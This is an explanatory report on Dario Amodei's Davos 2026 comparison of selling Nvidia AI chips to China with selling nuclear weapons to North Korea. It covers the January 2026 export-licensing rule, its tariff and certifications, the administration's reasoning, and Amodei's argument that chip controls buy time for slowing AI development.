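# Dario Amodei's Davos 2026 attack on selling Nvidia AI chips to China

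## What Amodei said at Davos, and the background

On 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was speaking in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. He was criticizing President Donald Trump's decision six weeks earlier to let the American chip company Nvidia sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's smaller rival AMD was seeking permission to sell a comparable chip, the MI325X.

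Amodei co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Anthropic builds the Claude AI models and sells access to them. It runs those models partly on Nvidia's chips, and in November 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest in Anthropic.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of selling to China. He founded the company with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He resigned in November 2026 amid reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese asset, and Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). On 3 December 2026 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators asked him about the smuggling of American chips into China.

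Amodei and Jensen Huang had been quarrelling in public for months before Davos. In June 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO* (Nolan, 2025) reported Huang's doubts about Amodei's predictions on AI and jobs. Amodei responded on a podcast on 30 July, denying that he was trying to control the AI industry and saying that being called a "doomer" made him very angry (Fortune, 2025).

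### The interview and the panel

Amodei made the comparison twice that day, in an interview with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, and on a World Economic Forum panel. A photograph in Fortune (2026) shows him that Tuesday at Bloomberg House, the company's venue in Davos.

"It would be a big mistake to ship these chips," Amodei told Micklethwait, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). "I think this is crazy," he said, calling it "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He argued that the US was many years ahead of China in its ability to make chips and had no reason to give up that lead. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026) reports that he also said the heads of Chinese AI companies themselves say "It's the embargo on chips that's holding us back." He said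 of the administration, "I hope they change their mind."

Bloomberg also quoted him on the "incredible national security implications" of the sales. In a longer quotation in PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'*, however, the phrase refers to building AI models that are "essentially cognition". Amodei was describing the AI he expects, which he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, and asked his listeners to imagine as many as 100 million people, each smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, under the control of one country or another. On this view, the chips matter because such a system would run on them.

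Published versions of the interview differ on how Amodei's North Korea sentence ended. Bloomberg's written report stops at "North Korea". PC Gamer has him continuing "and, you know, bragging", with no mention of Boeing. TechRadar's *'I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea'* ends the sentence with "bragging that Boeing made the casings". eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) has the same ending but puts "bragging that" in square brackets, which usually means an editor supplied the words. Most likely, Amodei mentioned both the bragging and Boeing in a loose spoken sentence, and reporters tidied it up in different ways. His essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, supports this. In it, six days after the interview, he wrote of selling the weapons and then "bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing".

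The panel was called "The Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can do the full range of human mental work. Amodei spoke alongside Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated. The World Economic Forum has published a transcript, which was made with speech-recognition software and may contain small errors.

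Minton Beddoes raised the chip sales herself, describing American policy as going as fast as possible while selling chips to China. She said the administration seemed to be doing the opposite of what Amodei recommended. He replied that his advice had not changed, and that withholding chips was one of the biggest things the US could do to gain time. Hassabis had said AGI might be five to ten years away. Amodei, who thought one or two years possible, said that he would prefer the slower schedule, but that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace and no one could easily enforce an agreement to slow down. If the US stopped selling the chips, he said, the race would be "between me and Demis", and he was confident that they could work that out.

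She then put to him the administration's argument that America should sell the chips to bind China into US supply chains. Amodei said this might make sense for something like telecoms equipment, where a government could reasonably want data centres around the world to contain Nvidia chips rather than chips from the Chinese company Huawei. But he compared the decision on AI to asking whether to "sell nuclear weapons to North Korea because that produces some profit for Boeing", after which people could point to the Boeing-made cases and declare that the US was winning. He added that the US had taken more aggressive steps against China that he thought were much less effective than withholding the chips.

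The Boeing clause responds to the administration's case for the sales. Supporters say that America wins when other countries build on American hardware. Amodei replies that the maker's nationality is no comfort if the product is dangerous enough. On the panel he mocked the profit from the sales, and in the interview, according to the fuller versions of the quotation, he mocked the boast about American manufacture. Bloomberg's shorter quotation includes the claim about danger but omits the argument about trade.

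### Chips, compute and export licences

An AI chip is a processor built to do many calculations at the same time. The main processor in an ordinary computer works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. An AI model consists largely of numbers that a computer must multiply and add in enormous batches, so a chip that does thousands of these operations at once finishes far sooner. Nvidia introduced its graphics processing unit, or GPU, in 1999 for video games, because drawing a picture on a screen also takes many small calculations in parallel. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI, according to ABC News.

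AI companies use these chips to train models and then to run them. In training, they feed a model vast amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training a leading model occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Once the model is in use, chips in a data centre calculate an answer each time a user asks a question. Answering one question takes much less computation than training, but a popular product has to answer a great many.

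"Compute" is the calculation available for both jobs. It depends mainly on how many chips a company has and how good they are, but also on memory and the speed of the links between chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast, stacked kind that is in short supply. Only a few companies can manufacture the chips. On the panel, Amodei described an exponential relationship between the compute that goes into a model and its capability, and a similar one between capability and revenue. If he is right, whoever controls the supply of chips has a good deal of control over who can build the strongest models.

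Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips reached the market in 2022. It includes the H100 and the later H200, which has the same processing power but more and faster memory. Blackwell followed Hopper, and in January 2026 Nvidia was preparing the generation after that, Vera Rubin. When Amodei spoke, the H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best product. It was also the strongest AI chip that an American company could lawfully sell to China, and eWeek noted at the time that it was still powerful enough to train and run large models.

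An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer abroad. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need one. Its rules cover Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them, because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. A government can open or close a market without changing the list of products that need a licence, by changing how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is an exceptional reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they judge each one against stated conditions.

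### The controls before Davos

President Joe Biden's administration introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. BIS required licences for the most advanced AI chips bound for China, with a presumption of denial. Its test combined a chip's processing power with how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products whose slower links put them outside the test, so it could keep selling them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train the model behind R1, whose strong results startled the American industry in January 2025.

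BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link speed test and relied chiefly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that companies could not get round the limit by selling smaller chips. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through them. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rules, the H20. It had about a seventh of the H100's TPP but plenty of fast memory, which made it weak for training and fairly good for running models.

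Trump's administration at first went further than Biden's. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, too, would need a licence, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

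That October, Phenomenal World (2025) attributed these moves to a wider change of purpose. Biden's officials had tried to protect an American advantage by keeping the best chips at home, while Trump's wanted to spread the "American AI technology stack" (US chips and the software and models that run on them) around the world. The essay judged that the earlier restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, which is close to what Nvidia had been telling Washington.

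Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October 2025. He said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, which he called a tariff. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. For three years Nvidia had designed weaker chips to comply with BIS's changing limits. Trump was now allowing the sale of a chip that Nvidia had built for its customers everywhere. In January 2026, shortly before the Davos meeting, BIS changed its rules to put the H200 and similar chips under case-by-case review.

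### First reactions

News organisations picked up the remark within hours. Axios' *This is crazy* (2026) described Amodei as "blasting" the sales in its headline. SiliconANGLE noted that he had said much the same at Davos a year earlier, when he urged the US to keep its export ban and spoke of "1984 scenarios, or worse". This time, the comparison made his position quotable, and he was criticising a decision that the government had already taken.

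Several reporters were struck more by Amodei's commercial interests than by his argument. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia, whose sales he was attacking, was a major investor in Anthropic. eWeek called it "a bit unusual" to rebuke an investor and wondered whether the investment would still go ahead. PC Gamer argued more cynically that Anthropic had revenue forecasts to protect, and had presented a commercial worry as a security one because few people would listen to a company complaining about lost sales.

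The audience's reaction is harder to establish. TechRadar described a "stunned audience" and people who were "audibly shocked", but SiliconANGLE, eWeek and PC Gamer don't mention any such reaction. TechRadar also said that Amodei never named China, but SiliconANGLE and PC Gamer both quote him naming it, so TechRadar's account of the reaction deserves some caution.

Most conversations among the Davos elite that week were about AI or Trump, according to Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026), and Amodei's remark concerned both. In a separate interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, he described a "nightmare" in which some 10 million people, most of them in Silicon Valley, pull away economically from everyone else. Semafor's Reed Albergotti wrote that two summits were under way in the town, one about Greenland, Venezuela and the world order, and the other a technology conference for making deals.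 Semafor took Amodei's comments as a reminder of how closely the two were linked.

Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) set Amodei's comparison beside a remark by Hassabis, who put China's technology only months behind America's. This is compatible with Amodei's "many years", because Amodei was talking about the ability to make chips and Hassabis about AI. Supporters of the sales can read a long lag in chips and a short one in AI as a sign that the chip controls had achieved little, whereas Amodei took it to mean that chips were the main thing still holding China back.

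## What the US approved in January 2026, and the administration's reasons

On 13 January 2026, a week before Amodei called the policy crazy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to carry out Trump's December announcement. It took effect two days later. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out how officials should treat applications to sell a certain class of chip to China, and what an exporter has to promise before they will consider an application on its merits. It does not approve any sales.

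### What the rule changed

American companies still need a licence, as they have since October 2023, to send China any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Officials had reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. Some lawyers describe that standard as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

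The rule moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to case-by-case review. Exporters must supply a set of certifications to qualify, and applications without them still face the old presumption of denial. BIS and the other reviewing agencies can also reject a complete application at their discretion. BIS estimated that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year.

Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, and the presumption of denial would still apply if Nvidia shipped H200s straight from there to Shenzhen. It would also apply to H200s that a reseller already held in Malaysia, or that one company in China wanted to pass to another.

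Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries don't benefit either. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide for exporters, gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent, whose order would still be denied. So a Chinese company can apply to put H200s in a data centre in China, but has almost no chance of getting them for one it owns abroad. Morgan Lewis says this is meant to stop buyers from routing orders through third countries.

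### Where the performance limits fall

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

Multiplying by the bit length lets BIS compare speeds that manufacturers quote for different kinds of number. The H200 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost exactly the same TPP. BIS doesn't count the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

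The same sum for four chips, using the manufacturers' published speeds, gives these results:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

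The MI325X is under the TPP limit by less than half a percent. BIS probably started from two products it was willing to see sold and set the limit just above the stronger one. Blackwell has about 1.7 times the permitted TPP.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. It matters most for running models, because the chip has to keep reading the model's internal numbers to generate an answer. The H20 was useful for that work, which showed why a limit on processing power alone would miss some useful chips.

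BIS accepted only chips that were already commercially available in the US when it published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new Blackwell chip that just fits the limits, the way it designed the H800 and H20 to fit earlier rules. Nvidia had been pushing to export a version of Blackwell to China. Some US officials saw the H200 as a compromise, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

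### What an exporter must certify

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to tell BIS, with supporting evidence, that:

- it already sells the chip in the US, and how many it has shipped to customers there;
- the exports will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips;
- making chips for China will not take factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users;
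- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of those to US customers;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred user will reach them over a network;
- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has listed any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- a buyer that rents out computing power will not pass a model trained on the chips to anyone whom BIS does not know about;
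- the buyer has physical security at the site, which the exporter describes;
- an independent laboratory in the US will test every shipment before it leaves.

The 50 percent cap is the rule's only numerical limit on volume. BIS's introduction counts units shipped, while the binding text counts total TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single chip model. If an exporter had sold American customers a million H200s since launch, it could send China 500,000, or a third of the combined total. The cap rises with past American sales, regardless of China's needs or the military risk. There is some doubt about whether it applies to each licence or to all exports combined. The law firm Covington (2026) describes it as a limit on chips exported under a licence, which could let several licences together exceed it, but BIS's introduction refers to aggregate shipments of the product, which suggests a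 limit on the total.

The promise about factory capacity is harder to keep if taken literally. The lawyer Vivian Dong points out in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that H200s use the same manufacturing processes as Blackwell chips, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes both, is severely short of capacity. Almost any new H200 production for China could displace chips that American customers wanted. Selling existing stock would avoid the problem, but Dong also notes reports that Nvidia was increasing H200 production to meet Chinese demand.

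BIS imposed new duties on remote access to the chips. It had long held that letting someone use a chip over a network was not in itself an export, and Morgan Lewis called the duties a "significant departure" from that policy. But they apply only to chips sold under these licences, and they depend heavily on information from the Chinese buyer. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate.

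The ban on military use is narrower than it sounds because it depends on BIS's own definitions and lists. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers Chinese military companies. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested, including 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Republican chairman of a House committee released the figures in November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) stressed that both companies were on the Pentagon's list, though the Pentagon identified Alibaba only in June, after the approvals. The approvals permit sales but don't show that any took place.

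The laboratory tests whether a chip is more powerful than the exporter says. It may test a sample from each batch, must have its headquarters in the US and can't have a stake in the deal. The test offers some protection against mislabelled chips but none against resale to the Chinese military. It also has a financial effect, because it brings the chips into the US.

### How the government takes its 25 percent

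Trump's December announcement left it unclear what the government would take 25 percent of. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* described the government's cut as a share of the profits. Trump also spoke of "25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value", and he put that version into effect on 14 January. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* imposed a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips from 15 January.

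Nvidia brings H200 chips from Taiwan to the US for testing before shipping them to China. It pays the tariff when the chips arrive in the US, which comes to $25 million on a shipment that customs officials value at $100 million. Companies that import goods and then re-export them can often reclaim the duty through a refund called drawback, but Trump's proclamation rules this out for these chips.

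Chips that stay in the US mostly escape the tariff. The proclamation exempts those for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and lets the commerce secretary add other uses. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers only chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 or between 20,800 and 21,100, and only if their memory bandwidth also falls within set ranges. The H200 fits the first band and the MI325X the second. A chip with a TPP of 19,000 would face no tariff, though it could still qualify for case-by-case review. The administration probably left that gap because it had two particular products in mind.

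This arrangement raises legal doubts under two statutes and the Constitution. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of a product that threatens national security. His stated reason was that America depends too heavily on foreign chips. But he exempted nearly all chips that Americans import for their own use, and taxed those that enter the country mainly because BIS requires them to be tested there. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether Section 232 authorizes this.

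The government can reasonably cite the Supreme Court, which held in 1976 that Section 232 allows charges on imports and observed again in February 2026 that the law authorises duties. It can also argue that a company could avoid the tariff by making its chips in America, which is the sort of change the law exists to encourage. But doing so would take years, and the H200 is already an old product.

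The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, is a more direct obstacle because it forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The government can argue that this charge is separate from the licence because customs officers collect it on an import. Dong answers that the administration has only changed where it collects the money. The Congressional Research Service found in March that no court appears to have interpreted the ban, so the outcome is hard to predict.

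The Constitution's Export Clause also forbids the government to tax goods exported from an American state. The Supreme Court has applied this to charges on services closely tied to exporting, such as insurance for a voyage. Under the 15 percent deal for the H20, officials could say that the chips went from Taiwan to China and never left an American state. The H200s have to pass through America, which may weaken the government's case. Its best defence is that the tariff falls on imports and could, at least in theory, apply to some chips that stay in the country.

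Dong's argument that the charge is unlawful looks strong if the charge is judged by what it does, but weaker if judged by what the documents call it. A court may never rule on it. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January, but only to see company records. Dong argues that many others could sue, including cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers and AI developers, such as Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would get the chips.

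### The administration's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives the official reason, quoting Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau: "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security." Kessler added that selling H200s under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Trump had promised conditions that would keep national security strong. He was also open about wanting money, and said of the earlier H20 deal that he wanted Jensen Huang to "pay us as a country something".

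David Sacks, a venture capitalist who joined the administration in 2025 as its AI czar, wanted to sell China "not the best but lagging chips" in order to "take market share away from Huawei". He had said much the same about the H20 in July 2025, calling it a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Officials had also concluded that Huawei already offered systems of comparable power, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of Huawei's processors to make up for the weakness of each. If Chinese companies could buy those systems anyway, refusing them the H200 would cost Nvidia sales without holding China back much.

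The other part of the argument is that most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips, so switching to another manufacturer's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. White House officials expected Chinese developers with H200s to keep building for Nvidia's system and put less effort into a Chinese one. According to *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025), the plan was to keep approved buyers about 18 months behind the best chips and so keep them "hooked" on American technology.

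The January rule doesn't include that plan. It sets fixed numerical limits and covers only chips that were on sale when BIS published it. As Nvidia releases better products, Chinese buyers will fall further than 18 months behind unless BIS raises the limits. Critics who fear that the US will gradually approve chips closer to Blackwell can cite officials' stated intentions, but the rule is stricter than those intentions.

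In July 2025, when the H20 was the chip in question, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the US would not sell China its best chips, or "our second best stuff, not even our third best". He told CNBC that China would get the fourth best because "we want to keep having the Chinese use the American technology stack", as Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* reported. Five months later Trump approved the H200, which is far stronger than the H20 and which the Congressional Research Service calls Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Lutnick still maintained that the US was withholding its best chips. By April 2026 he was assuring senators at a hearing that China was not getting Blackwell, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*.

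Lutnick also defended the safeguards in February, saying the terms were very detailed and "those terms Nvidia must live with". Nvidia had reportedly not yet agreed to some of them, including the customer screening meant to keep the chips from China's military. Lutnick deferred to Trump when asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on use, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). He also deferred to Trump on the decision to permit the sales, which had followed a trade truce between Trump and Xi. Diplomacy may therefore have mattered more than the public arguments about Huawei suggest, though Lutnick's remarks don't establish this.

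The administration's case also has a problem with how many chips would be sold. Officials told Albergotti that too few H200s would reach China to help its companies challenge American cloud providers abroad. But sales would have to be large to take significant market share from Huawei or keep most Chinese developers on CUDA. There may be a number of chips that would achieve this without helping Chinese companies compete abroad, but the administration hasn't said what it is. The 50 percent cap doesn't settle the question, because the cap is based on how many H200s Americans have bought.

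Sacks doubted within days that the plan would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said on 12 December 2025, after a report that Beijing would limit purchases. He thought the Chinese government had understood the American strategy and was protecting Huawei. Lutnick gave a similar explanation in April for the lack of sales, according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. White House officials took Beijing's reluctance as a sign that they were right about the effect on Huawei. Perhaps they were, but Beijing's ability to refuse the chips also meant that it could decide how far the strategy went.

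By July, China had received "a small quantity" of the chips, Kessler told Congress. He said that BIS had turned down some orders and that buyers had to accept inspections. He did not say whether any inspection had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington.

The administration kept its position on older chips while tightening other controls. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Four days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips were necessary, telling CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place." A BIS spokesperson said H200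 licensing still followed the January rule. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite holding approvals.

### How the H200 compares with Chinese chips

Bessent, Sacks and Lutnick all compared the H200 with Nvidia's newest products. It is more useful for Chinese buyers to compare it with the chips China can make, and to consider how many it can make, because an older Nvidia chip can still be the best one available there.

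David Feith (2026) made this objection to the Senate Banking Committee in June, in *AI and the American Dream*. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called H200s "far beyond anything China can produce at scale". He testified that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The H200 has better memory than the H100, so it would be further ahead. In July, FDD also called the H200 far more advanced than any Chinese competitor.

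The CloudMatrix 384 doesn't resolve this, because Huawei gets its performance by using more chips, and China struggles to make enough of them. The system may also be poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in December 2025 that Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea. If so, he argued, officials were judging Chinese production partly by parts made elsewhere (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

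Scarcity also weakens the argument about market share. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, an H200 sold in China adds to the country's supply without taking a customer from Huawei. H200 sales would hurt Huawei only if they left it with unsold chips, forced down its prices or persuaded developers not to prepare for its future products. Even then, Beijing could make up the lost income, and in December 2025 it was considering as much as $70 billion in support for Chinese chipmakers. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the idea that sales would discourage Chinese competitors a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

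The administration's best reply is a longer-term argument from the technology writer Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes. Thompson argued that the H200 decision returned to an older American practice of keeping the newest technology at home and selling older technology abroad. He said the controls had left the US in a "messy middle". They hadn't stopped Huawei from building systems that could train large models, but they had cost Nvidia money for research and given all of China a reason to do without American chips. This is a serious argument about the next decade, but the H200 would still be an improvement for China now. Feith also points out that China's government had been pursuing self-sufficiency long before the chip controls.

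The objection will lose force as Chinese manufacturing improves. Once China can make chips as good as the H200 in large numbers, selling it H200s will add little, and Bessent's view of older chips will be easier to defend. Feith's evidence indicates that China had not reached that point by mid-2026.

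## Amodei's case for withholding the chips

Amodei gave the subject only a few sentences at Davos, but he had been publishing the argument behind them since January 2025. It has five steps:

1. AI companies will soon build the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that he described at Davos.
2. A government that had such a system before its rivals could gain lasting military superiority, or repress its own people more deeply than any government has managed before.
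3. A model's capability depends mainly on the compute that goes into it.
4. China has the engineers to build such a system but cannot make enough good chips.
5. Refusing to sell China the chips therefore does more than any other single measure to stop it from getting there first.

### From compute to power

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. A year later, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript of the Davos panel, he explained that he expected it so soon because models that are good at coding and AI research help to build the next models, which are better at both. Hassabis was less sure that this process would work without people. He said a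 computer can check code and mathematics quickly, but a prediction in chemistry may need an experiment.

AI progress since then has supported Amodei's case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He has a commercial interest in promoting his company, but outsiders also describe this acceleration. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) describe researchers whose models help them develop new ones faster and faster.

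Amodei gave his fullest account of the military danger in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. An opponent even three years behind, he wrote, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. AI could also aid repression. An automated army could obey orders that human soldiers might refuse, and a surveillance system could work out the private details of every citizen's life from information already available.

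The third step comes from scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably when trained with more compute and data. Amodei helped document them at OpenAI. In the DeepSeek essay he illustrated them with made-up figures, in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

DeepSeek's success seemed to undermine this, because the company reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model it built R1 on. Amodei replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling, by his guess about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the American models of the year before, so he thought it would have been normal for it to cost about an eighth as much. He added that AI companies don't buy fewer chips when training gets cheaper, because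 they put the savings into a smarter model.

The same guess can be used to convert chips roughly into time, though Amodei doesn't do the calculation himself. If American companies have ten times China's compute and both countries discover the same efficiencies at the same rate, China can match today's best American model once training it takes a tenth as much compute. At a fourfold improvement each year, that takes log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years. If imports double China's compute, the ratio falls to five and the wait falls to about 1.2 years. Each doubling therefore shortens the US lead by about half a year. This estimate leaves out any growth in China's own chip production and anything China learns by copying, both of which would shorten the wait.

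Amodei based the fourth step at Davos on what the heads of Chinese AI companies say. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did tell the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but that the bans on advanced chips were. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, agrees that Chinese laboratories are short of compute, but it blames a lack of capital as well as the export controls. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some Chinese companies would therefore stay behind even if they could buy any chip. The controls explain part of the gap, but less of it than Amodei suggests.

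Anthropic has put the conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei called well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". That December, testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra's version is easier to defend because Washington can decide which chips Nvidia may ship but can do little about China's supply of engineers or its government's ambitions.

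### Buying time for a slowdown

Amodei made a second argument on the panel, which got less attention than his nuclear comparison. He said that without chip sales the race would be "between me and Demis". If China were held back, a few Western companies could agree to slow down without being overtaken, and their governments could enforce the agreement.

Amodei argues that export controls would let America develop AI more slowly, whereas people usually defend them as a way to win the AI race. His argument also answers a common complaint, that he warns against racing while urging his government to stay ahead. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, raised this with him in early 2025, he said the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race between equally matched countries.

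By September 2026 Amodei had turned the wish into a three-step plan. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, says that under Amodei's plan democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China (Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*).

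The American lead therefore limits how much extra time developers can take, and it is currently small. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he wrote that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier.

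Even modest measures could use up a few months of the lead. In November Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). His estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the present lead would allow for that one measure and little more.

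Amodei's plan for slowing AI development therefore includes chip controls. In the September essay, he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). By his own figures, the lead needs to widen, because the year or two he wants is several times longer than the lead he described in July.

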